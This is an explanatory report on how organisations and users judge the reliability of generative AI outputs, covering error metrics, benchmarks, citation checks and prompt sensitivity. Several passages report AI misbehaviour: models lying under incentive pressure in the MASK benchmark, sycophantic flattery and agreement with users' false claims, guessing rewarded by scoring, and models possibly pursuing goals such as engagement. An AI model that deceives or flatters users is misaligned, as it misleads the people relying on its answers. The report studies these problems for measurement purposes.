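# How organisations and users judge when generative AI outputs are reliable or misleading

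## What does it mean for an AI output to be reliable, and who has to judge it?

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, code or other content in response to an instruction. Language models, which produce text, build an answer one small piece, or token, at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system usually picks one partly by chance, with a setting called temperature controlling the degree of randomness. Identical requests can therefore produce different answers (*Irresponsible Counselors*, 2026). Many of these answers are right, but others are wrong in ways that are hard to see. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support.

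Anyone who uses a generative AI system has to judge both whether a particular answer is right and how often the system gives acceptable answers to questions of that kind. These judgements can lead to different conclusions about whether accepting an answer was sensible. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, takes an example from the researchers Fok and Weld. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on some task and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts the system's answer, the choice is appropriate given how accurate they could expect the system to be, even on the rare occasion when the answer is wrong and accepting it turns out to be a mistake.

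Passi and colleagues think expected correctness is a better standard for generative AI, because many outputs are partly right and people often don't have the ground truth (the correct answer, established independently of the model) when they have to decide. But this standard only helps people who already know roughly how accurate to expect the outputs to be, and they can't work out an accuracy rate from a single answer.

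### The parts of a configuration

An accuracy rate belongs to a configuration, meaning everything that shapes an output. Take a chatbot on a shop's website that answers questions about refunds. Its configuration includes:

- the version of the language model;
- the company's standing instructions, for instance on when to pass a customer to a member of staff;
- settings such as temperature;
- the documents that the system retrieves, above all the refund policy;
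- connected tools, such as a database that returns the date of an order.

A fault outside the model can produce a wrong answer even when the model works as before. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component appears to have failed. A refund chatbot would make the same mistake if its files contained last year's policy.

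For this reason Pan and colleagues accept a claim of reliability only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. When the company changes a prompt, model or tool, it has to record the change and retest whatever the change affects, because the old evidence may no longer hold. If the chatbot cannot find the relevant rule and hands the customer to a member of staff, they count this as reliable behaviour, even though the chatbot has not answered the question. But they count a correct answer that rests on unsound reasoning as a failure, which is a stricter standard than a customer who only wants the right deadline would apply.

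Even for a fixed configuration, average accuracy leaves out a good deal, including how consistently a system succeeds or fails at the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure of this consistency for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The tester runs each task several times, calculates (2*p* − 1)² from the task's share of successes *p*, and averages the results over all tasks.

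Two imaginary refund chatbots could each be right 90% of the time on 100 questions and still get different scores on this measure. Chatbot A is always right on 90 of the questions and always wrong on the other ten, so *p* is 1 or 0 for every question and the score is 1. Chatbot B is right nine times in ten on every question, so *p* is 0.9 and the score is 0.64. The company can find chatbot A's ten bad questions and send them to staff, but it can't do this with chatbot B, which may get any question wrong. Rabanser and colleagues also test whether performance stays the same when questions are reworded, since a customer may write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan" and mean the same thing. Reliability, then, is how often a given configuration gives acceptable outputs on a given kind of task, across rewordings and repeated runs.

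### How an output can mislead

A misleading output leads a reasonable reader to a false belief, whatever caused it. The simplest example is a false statement, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case that Pan and colleagues cite, where the airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

An unsupported citation is a separate fault because the claim may be true even if the cited source does not exist or does not support it. Pan and colleagues mention a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which cited nonexistent works and included a fabricated quotation from a court. An output can also mislead by omission, even when every sentence is true. The refund chatbot may correctly state that customers can return shoes within 30 days but leave out that the shoes must be unworn. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even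 when doing so makes its answer less accurate. For example, a customer mistakenly writes that sale items are surely refundable, and the chatbot confirms it in a friendly reply.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, add "pragmatic distortion", meaning statements that are technically true but mislead through framing or selective emphasis. They examined 50 benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to score models. All 50 tested for fabricated content, nine tested for omission, and only three touched on pragmatic distortion. A good score on such benchmarks is therefore mainly evidence that a model avoids false statements. Omission is harder to test because someone must first decide what the answer should contain.

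Deception in the stronger sense means that a model states something it represents as false. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure this by separating the truth, the model's belief and the model's statement. A model is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth, and it lies if its statement differs from its belief and it intends the receiver to accept the statement. The researchers identify the belief by asking about the same fact several times in neutral terms and looking for consistent answers. They obtain the statement by putting the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood.

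Suppose the shop's refund window is 30 days. A chatbot that says 60 days however the question is worded is inaccurate but honest. By this definition, a chatbot is lying if it says 30 days in answer to a neutral question but 60 when its instructions pressure it to close a sale. The definition simplifies belief to a stable pattern of answers. It also simplifies intent, because Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into their scenarios without checking for it separately.

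A reader usually cannot tell these cases apart, because the same words can come from any of them. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and fill the gap with something plausible. It may have access to mixed evidence but go along with what the user seems to believe, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may pursue an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. To separate these causes, researchers have to vary the incentives, question the model in other ways or examine its internal workings. An explanation based on a model's internal workings is a different kind of evidence from a record of how often its answers are right.

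The text of an answer may not show whether it is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) points out that correct and hallucinated responses can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Users may also miss sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues (2026), in the journal *Science*, found that AI models affirmed the actions of people seeking personal advice 49% more often than human respondents did. Yet participants judged sycophantic and non-sycophantic systems to be objective at the same rate, according to Stanford University (2026). The study's senior author, Dan Jurafsky, said that users know models flatter. Participants seem to have known this in general without recognising it in their own conversations, although ratings of objectivity are only an indirect sign of what people notice.

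### Who judges, and what each of them can see

The provider, the company that develops a model or system and supplies it to others, knows how it trained the model and can observe use in aggregate, but it generally does not know what the shop's refund policy ought to be. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work or services, knows the policy and holds logs of its own conversations. The logs show what the chatbot wrote, but the deployer learns whether it was right only when someone compares the replies with the policy. Complaints are a poor substitute for this comparison because a customer who believed a wrong answer may never complain. Pan and colleagues also warn that a count of incidents cannot be converted into a rate unless someone has recorded the amount of use.

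Professionals who consult a language model in their own field can often recognise an error without help, but they may still not verify the output by checking it against a separate source. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers over AI-generated filings with fabricated citations, and that the courts treated these as failures of professional verification rather than excusable tool errors.

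Ordinary users have the least information for judging an answer. A customer typically sees one answer and has no repeated runs to compare it with. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) observe in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that users usually can't see the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a fare is also trying to arrange a journey, not to test the chatbot. In the Air Canada case, the correct information was available elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal still held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

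Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, conclude that no single actor can ensure the reliability of AI agents. They were writing about systems more autonomous than a refund chatbot, but the chatbot presents a similar problem because the people who read its answers are rarely the ones who could recognise a wrong refund rule.

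### Matching reliance to what the system can do

The idea that people should trust a machine as far as its abilities warrant is older than generative AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic equipment, is its standard statement. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so a person may trust a system and still not use it, for lack of time or because using it takes too much effort.

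Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities, a definition they credit to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short is distrust. Lee and See also ask whether trust is specific. A customer with specific trust might rely on the refund chatbot for the return address but doubt what it says about the rules for sale items.

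For generative AI, Passi and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting outputs that are right and rejecting outputs that are wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Suppose a user receives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and decides as follows:

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 855 | 45 (underreliance) | 900 |
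| Answer is wrong | 60 (overreliance) | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Of the 915 answers the user accepts, 60 (6.6%) are wrong. If the user accepted every answer, 10% would be wrong. The user rejects 40 wrong answers but also 45 right ones. Whether this scrutiny is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong refund is compared with a needless call to the shop.

Of the chatbot's 1,000 answers, 90% are right and the user accepts 91.5%. If asked how reliable the chatbot is, the user might well say "about 90% are right", which would be excellent calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often the answers are right. Yet the user accepts 60 of the 100 wrong answers. Telling right answers from wrong ones, case by case, is a separate ability called discrimination, and Steyvers and colleagues measure the two separately in people who use language models. This user's discrimination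 is weak. One way to express it is to pair every right answer with every wrong one, which gives 90,000 pairs here. The user accepts the right answer and rejects the wrong one in 38% of them, does the reverse in 3%, and treats both answers alike in the remaining 59%.

Confidence can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination, meaning that it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Suppose a user puts 90% confidence on each of the 1,000 answers. That matches the share that are right, but it doesn't help the user choose which to reject. If the user rejected 85 at random, about 92 of the remaining 915 would be wrong, which is still 10%. A notice on the shop's website that the chatbot is right nine times in ten would correct a customer who had expected 99%, and it might persuade the customer to check an answer before relying on it for an expensive purchase. But it would not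 show which answers were wrong. For that, the customer needs a sign that differs between right and wrong answers, or a source outside the chatbot to check against.

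## How do studies find out how often outputs are wrong?

To measure how often a chatbot is wrong, researchers collect a set of its answers, decide what counts as an error, mark every answer and divide the number of errors by a total. They do this in four main ways. They ask questions whose answers they already know, have experts mark answers to realistic questions, check whether the sources an answer cites exist and support it, or sample real conversations. The same system can have very different error rates, depending on the method and on which total the researchers use.

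### Questions with known answers

In the simplest design, researchers write questions with short, definite answers, put them to a model and compare each reply with the correct answer. Marking is quick and every model gets the same questions, so the design works well for comparing models. It can't cover tasks that have no single short answer, such as summarising a report.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test of this kind that they built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An automated agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. It rewrote or dropped ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council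 case decided in 2020. The team tried the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard. One of the questions, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), is in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given".

The models have no search tools or documents, so the test measures what they can recall. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A model grader (a language model that marks another model's outputs) then sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. On a question about the heating value of coal coke, for example, 24.8 is correct, 25 partially correct and 28.0 incorrect. Jackson and colleagues chose this grader because it agreed with human markers more closely than three other models did, but any mistakes it makes still affect the scores.

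The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis had scored GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. The company now labels some results version 1.1, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable.

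Claude Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Since its index was 43, it must have answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, despite instructions to decline when it didn't know. The questions are difficult and the model had no access to a search engine, so its error rate would probably be lower for the things most people ask.

### What the errors are a share of

Suppose two systems each receive 100 questions. System A answers all of them and gets 70 right. System B gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 30.

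| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of the answers given | 30% | 14% |
| Wrong, as a share of the questions not answered correctly | 100% | 25% |

A has the higher accuracy, but a person who acts on whatever the system writes will be misled three times as often by A as by B. Jackson and colleagues call the last row the hallucination rate. It measures what a system does when it doesn't have the right answer, and is easily misread as the share of answers that are wrong.

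The figures for GPT-5.5, all based on the same 6,000 replies, show how large the gap can be. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed it first on accuracy, at 57%, but third on the index, at 20, which means it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly. Between 37% and 39% of the answers it gave were wrong, depending on how many of the remaining replies were partially correct and how many were refusals. Its hallucination rate works out at 86%.

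Other researchers calculate the hallucination rate with a different denominator. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests how well models can describe people, places and other subjects, uses all responses. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a matching description 38.8% of the time. Llama declined to answer far more often, and its hallucination rate was 30%, compared with 59% for Gemma. The AA-Omniscience formula would give rates of about 49% and 96% for the same results.

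A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it has little knowledge and declines to answer almost every question. The lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis list in September 2026 was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. Someone choosing a system needs to know at least how often it gives right answers and how often it gives wrong ones.

### Why models guess, and what a wrong answer should cost

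Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to guess. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. The team asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues first explain why a model makes such errors at all. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare the model's task with a simpler one, sorting statements into valid and invalid. They prove that, under certain conditions, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice the share of statements it would sort wrongly. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only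 once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from declining to answer, so guessing is always the better choice. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They think a few extra tests for hallucination won't change much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

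"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question's instructions to discourage guessing. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score from answering is *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3). A model with an 80% chance of being right would then gain 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance would lose 0.2.

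These penalties reverse the order of the two imaginary systems:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | System A's score | System B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | −30 |

B scores higher than A once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds half a point. At a threshold of 0.9, both systems would score higher by declining every question. The scores in the table are calculated as if neither system changes its behaviour when the threshold changes, whereas Kalai and colleagues state the threshold in the instructions so that a model can decline more often as the penalty for errors rises.

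One objection to penalising wrong answers is that it can reward a model for being useless. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of 36 on their index in November 2025, although no model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. *KGHaluBench* found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions, and argues that a model that declines should at least point the user to a reliable source.

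It is also unclear who should set the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which differs between applications and users. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. Their scheme also treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is mostly invented.

A penalty only helps a model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can adjust their answers to a stated threshold. The AA-Omniscience results give some reason to doubt that they can, because models there still answer many questions wrongly even when told to decline if unsure, though the instruction doesn't give a numerical penalty.

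The argument about scoring also doesn't show how much benchmarks affect training. It proves that guessing gives the best score on most tests, but only assumes, plausibly, that those tests influence AI companies. *Jais 3* (2026), a report by the developers of a family of Arabic-centred models, offers indirect evidence that guessing isn't inevitable. The developers tested models in Arabic and English, measuring what they knew separately from whether they declined to answer. They report that their six models mostly declined when they couldn't give the right answer, while two of the three frontier models they tested nearly always guessed. An independent test would carry more weight than the developers' own comparison.

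### Expert marking of realistic answers

Most questions people ask chatbots have no one-line correct answer to compare with, so researchers ask people who know the subject to mark the chatbot's full answers against written criteria. These markers can notice missing context or misleading emphasis, which a comparison with one correct answer would miss. But marking is slow, and the result depends on how strict the markers are.

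The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used this design to study answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", came from real audience searches. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible.

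Altogether, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added opinion and context, without knowing which assistant had written them. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. By this standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant accuracy problems and 14% lacked important context. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

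The headline figure of 45% therefore covers more than false answers, since an accurate answer with no source would also count towards it. The markers also worked for news organisations, which have an interest in how AI companies use their reporting. Hiding the assistants' names and having project teams check that evidence supported each significant issue reduced the risk of bias. These checks would have been less likely to catch errors that a journalist had overlooked.

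These results now describe older products; ChatGPT, for example, ran on GPT-4o by default at the time. The BBC had done a similar study a few months earlier, and the share of answers it assessed as having significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes a Polish replication that her organisation, Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, presented in January 2026, with results close to those of the international studies.

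For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its staff marked the replies by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Asking every day reveals changes that a single round of questions would miss. Full Fact found many answers reliable, but others gave out-of-date figures or presented rules for one part of the UK as applying everywhere.

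The five chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. On 4 August Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had taken the total up to 1 August and subtracted the arrivals in July, but not those on 1 August. The arithmetic looked sound, so a reader would have had to redo it from the official statistics to find the mistake.

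The measured error rate can depend more on the criteria than on the chatbot. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a study from May 2026 in which Forum AI, a start-up, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Answers about elections failed 90% of the time on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Forum AI used its own model as the grader, with advice from experts. Anthropic responded that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

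Readers also need something to compare an error rate with. NPR's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that monitors falsehoods online. The researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They did better than traditional search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These questions were deliberately misleading, whereas the EBU study used ordinary ones, so the two studies' error rates shouldn't be compared directly.

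### Checking the cited sources

In another design, researchers check each citation in an answer to see whether the source exists, whether the details are right and whether the source supports the claim. A catalogue or a working link is enough for the first two checks, but someone has to read the source for the third.

Mallett (2025) reports in *Study* that researchers at Deakin University asked ChatGPT to write six literature reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. ChatGPT invented 35 of the 176 citations in the reviews, or 20%. Of the 141 real ones, 45% had errors such as a wrong date or page number, so 77 citations, or 44% of the total, were both real and correct. Most of the invented references included a digital object identifier, a code that links to a publication. Of those codes, 64% led to real papers on unrelated subjects, so a reader who checked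 only that the link worked would have missed that the reference was invented.

These 2025 figures are weak evidence about newer systems that search the web, but web access doesn't guarantee good citations. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec every day in September 2025. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, they gave him 839 links, of which 311 led to an article. The chatbot's summary fully matched the article for only 142 links, or 46% of those that led to an article and 17% of the total.

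For legal research tools, which find cases and draft answers from them, the important check is whether the cited cases support the statements attached to them. A lawyer could lose an argument by relying on a real case in which the court decided the opposite. Suppose a tool cites 100 real cases, but only 85 support the statements attached to them. A study that looked only for invented cases would find an error rate of 0%, while one that had lawyers read the judgments would find 15%. Even when every cited case supports its statement, the answer can be wrong if the tool missed a later case that overruled them, and checking only the answer's citations can't detect this.

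### Samples from real use

The most direct way to learn how often a system misleads its users is to check the replies it gave them. The shop with the refund chatbot could do this from its logs. Suppose the chatbot has 20,000 conversations in a month. The shop draws 400 at random, removes personal details, and has staff compare each reply with the refund policy. If 24 of those conversations contain a wrong reply, the error rate in the sample is 6%, and the rate for the whole month is probably between 4% and 9%. The sample needs to be random because checking only conversations that led to complaints would give a different error rate.

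A sample like this contains the questions customers ask, in their own words and in the right proportions. It is less useful for rare errors. If none of the 400 replies contains a particular dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 150 conversations in the month. Reviewers may also misread what a customer wanted. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles, an error that the conversation might not reveal.

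The EBU study partly follows this design, since its questions came from real searches. But the researchers chose the 30 questions mainly because many of the broadcasters had published something on those subjects, so the mix differed from what any particular person asks.

### Applying a published error rate to another task

The mix of questions can greatly change an error rate even when the systems stay the same. In the EBU study, not counting problems with sourcing, significant issues appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup matches and 47% of answers about how many people the Myanmar earthquake had killed, a figure that kept changing. If four-fifths of a person's questions were like the first and the rest like the second, about 17% of the answers would have significant issues. If the proportions were reversed, about 39% would.

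Knowledge tests need a similar adjustment. Jackson and colleagues deliberately made AA-Omniscience difficult and gave the models no tools, so its scores are a poor guide to how often a chatbot with web search will be wrong about everyday facts. They warn against assuming that a model they classed as reliable would also be reliable on other sets of questions. The ranking of models may also change with the subject. In their November 2025 results, models from three different companies led in the six subject areas, so the best model overall was not the best in every field.

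A study's published error rate may not hold for the shop's chatbot, even if both use the same model, because the chatbot is configured differently. The kinds of mistakes the study found are more likely to apply. Both the EBU and Full Fact found problems with facts that had recently changed, so the shop has good reason to begin its own tests with the parts of its refund policy it has just rewritten.

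## Which prompts and settings change how reliable the output is?

Before a language model answers a question, the system combines the company's standing instructions, any retrieved documents, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message into one text. The model builds its answer from all of it, so a change to any part can change the answer, even if a person would think the change irrelevant. Temperature and the reasoning setting, which controls how much working the model writes before it answers, work differently.

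### Wording and format

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a model's answers to change when a request is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Suppose the refund chatbot gives "30 days" a probability of 52% and "14 days" a probability of 46%. If a customer writes "send back" instead of "return", these figures might shift by a few points, which is enough to put the wrong answer ahead. If the probabilities were 98% and 1%, the same shift would leave "30 days" far ahead.

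*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites two early studies in which changing the prompt had very large effects. Sclar and colleagues changed only features such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model.

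Some work from 2026 finds that changing the prompt has almost no effect. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight models 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test, a multiple-choice test of logic and reading. One prompt only asked for the answer, another told the model it was an expert instructor and gave it a method for working through the choices, and a third told it to reply with a single letter. The five strongest models, which included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 97% and 99% with every prompt. They may have seen these questions in training, but they did about as well on 77 questions released after their training data ended.

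Results from medical studies are more mixed. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models in four equivalent ways whether a chest X-ray was normal. They measured how well the answers agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the prompt also contained old, unrelated reports, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947. In another experiment, with different templates and deliberately mismatched images and texts, these two models scored 0.76 and 0.75. Janus-Pro, a weaker open model, scored 0.24 and 0.05.

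Training a model on medical text doesn't reliably make it less sensitive to rewording. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, compared 16 open general and medical models and found that the medical ones were sometimes more stable and sometimes less. In tests of older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, found that swapping in synonyms usually did little harm, while reordering sentences or adding misleading cues did more. In one example, reordering a patient's description changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs. A version with different vocabulary kept the right diagnosis but broke the required output format, which could cause a failure if another program had to read the answer.

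These results are easier to reconcile if prompt sensitivity depends on how close the model is to giving a different answer. The strongest models answered almost every admission-test question correctly, so a small change to the prompt could probably have altered few of their answers. With weaker models or harder tasks, more answers are close enough to change.

A stable average can also hide changes in individual answers. When Ku shuffled the order of the answer choices, the score of a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, barely moved, from 56.7% to 57.5%. Yet the result changed on about 30% of the questions, with 150 answers going from right to wrong and 158 from wrong to right. For GPT-5, the result changed on five of the 1,037 questions. Much of the small model's variation was probably due to chance rather than the new order, since it also gave different answers when Ku repeated the same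 question.

Some rewordings used in experiments may change the prompt's meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues point out that automatic similarity measures can give a high score to opposite statements, such as "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain". They cite earlier work in which 38% of automatically generated rewordings changed the meaning. If researchers don't check for this, they may count a correct response to a different question as instability. Alkaeed and colleagues kept a rewording only if each version logically implied the other, and had a clinical expert audit the results.

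### Measuring success across many wordings

A standard benchmark asks each question in one wording, so it can't show whether the model would answer correctly if a user phrased the question differently. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a question's accessibility, the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly. If the refund chatbot gives the right deadline for six of eight wordings, that question's accessibility is 0.75. They call a question "reliable" if the model succeeds on every wording tested, "brittle" if it succeeds on only some and "absent" if it succeeds on none.

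Take the imaginary chatbots A and B again, both right 90% of the time, and suppose that they differ across wordings as they did across repeated runs. A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other ten in none, while B answers every question correctly in 90% of wordings. For a question with accessibility *a*, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen wordings succeeds is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*, and the chance that all of them succeed is *a*^*k*. Averaging over the questions gives:

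| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| One random wording succeeds | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of five wordings succeeds | 90% | over 99.9% |
| All five wordings succeed | 90% | 59% |

B is better for a programmer who can test each piece of generated code and ask again if it fails. A is better for the shop, because a customer who gets a wrong deadline will probably believe it and not try another wording.

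Faghih and colleagues tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions, and other models checked that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators agreed with these checks on about 97% to 98% of the pairs they reviewed. For the typical model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 37% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The share was 20% to 24% on tests of mathematics and software tool use.

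Which model a buyer should choose can depend on whether it must succeed with all five wordings or only one. Among 118 pairs of models with nearly the same average, about half switched order between these two standards. On the tool-use test, GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead of the small model Qwen-3 1.7B when all five wordings had to succeed, but 6.8 points behind when one was enough.

The method can ask half the questions in two wordings each, which takes as many runs as an ordinary benchmark that asks every question once. On five of the six benchmarks, this estimated average accessibility about as precisely as a full run estimates accuracy. The main weakness is that model-written rewordings may not match how real users write. An organisation could partly avoid this by taking wordings from its own logs.

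### The user's own opinion

When a customer writes that sale items are surely refundable, the chatbot bases its answer partly on that opinion, and training that rewarded agreement can give the opinion more influence. Researchers can measure this tendency to agree with users, called sycophancy, by asking a question neutrally, asking it again with a wrong opinion attached, and comparing the answers.

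When challenged, models sometimes accept claims they have already identified as false, according to a study for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics that one of the researchers describes in Stuff (2026). Each model wrote true and false statements about a subject such as a film or book, then judged in a separate conversation whether they were true. The researchers then challenged the model with its own false statements. A lack of knowledge can't fully explain the errors, because the models had judged the same statements correctly when nobody was pressing them.

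Sustained pressure from a user can make a model's answers much less reliable. Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, report that GPT-4o's accuracy on a difficult knowledge test was only 27% when they repeatedly tried to persuade it of wrong answers. They also report increasing sycophancy in newer open models. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the experiment involved several rounds of persuasion, so the figure is a poor estimate of how much one mistaken remark would reduce a current model's accuracy.

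A model that never changed its answer would do perfectly on a test of misleading persuasion whenever its first answer was correct, but users couldn't correct its mistakes. Tan and colleagues therefore measure responses to both misleading and corrective arguments.

Models can also remain accurate when a prompt expresses a false belief. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected 11 vaccine myths, even when the prompt presented the user as a convinced believer. Their replies to the believer were harder to read, though, so accurate corrections may have been difficult to follow. Vaccine myths are also a favourable case, since the training text probably contains many rebuttals of them but is unlikely to contain anything about one shop's rules on sale items.

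### Earlier turns of the conversation

In an ordinary chat, the system sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new message. A false claim from ten messages ago is therefore still part of the model's input, and so is the model's reply if it treated the claim as true.

Rodriguez, Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether repeating a false statement changes how a model responds to it. They used 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated some as many as 50 times in one conversation. According to Financial Express, GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. In 34 of the 100 sequences, it switched between rejecting and accepting the same statement.

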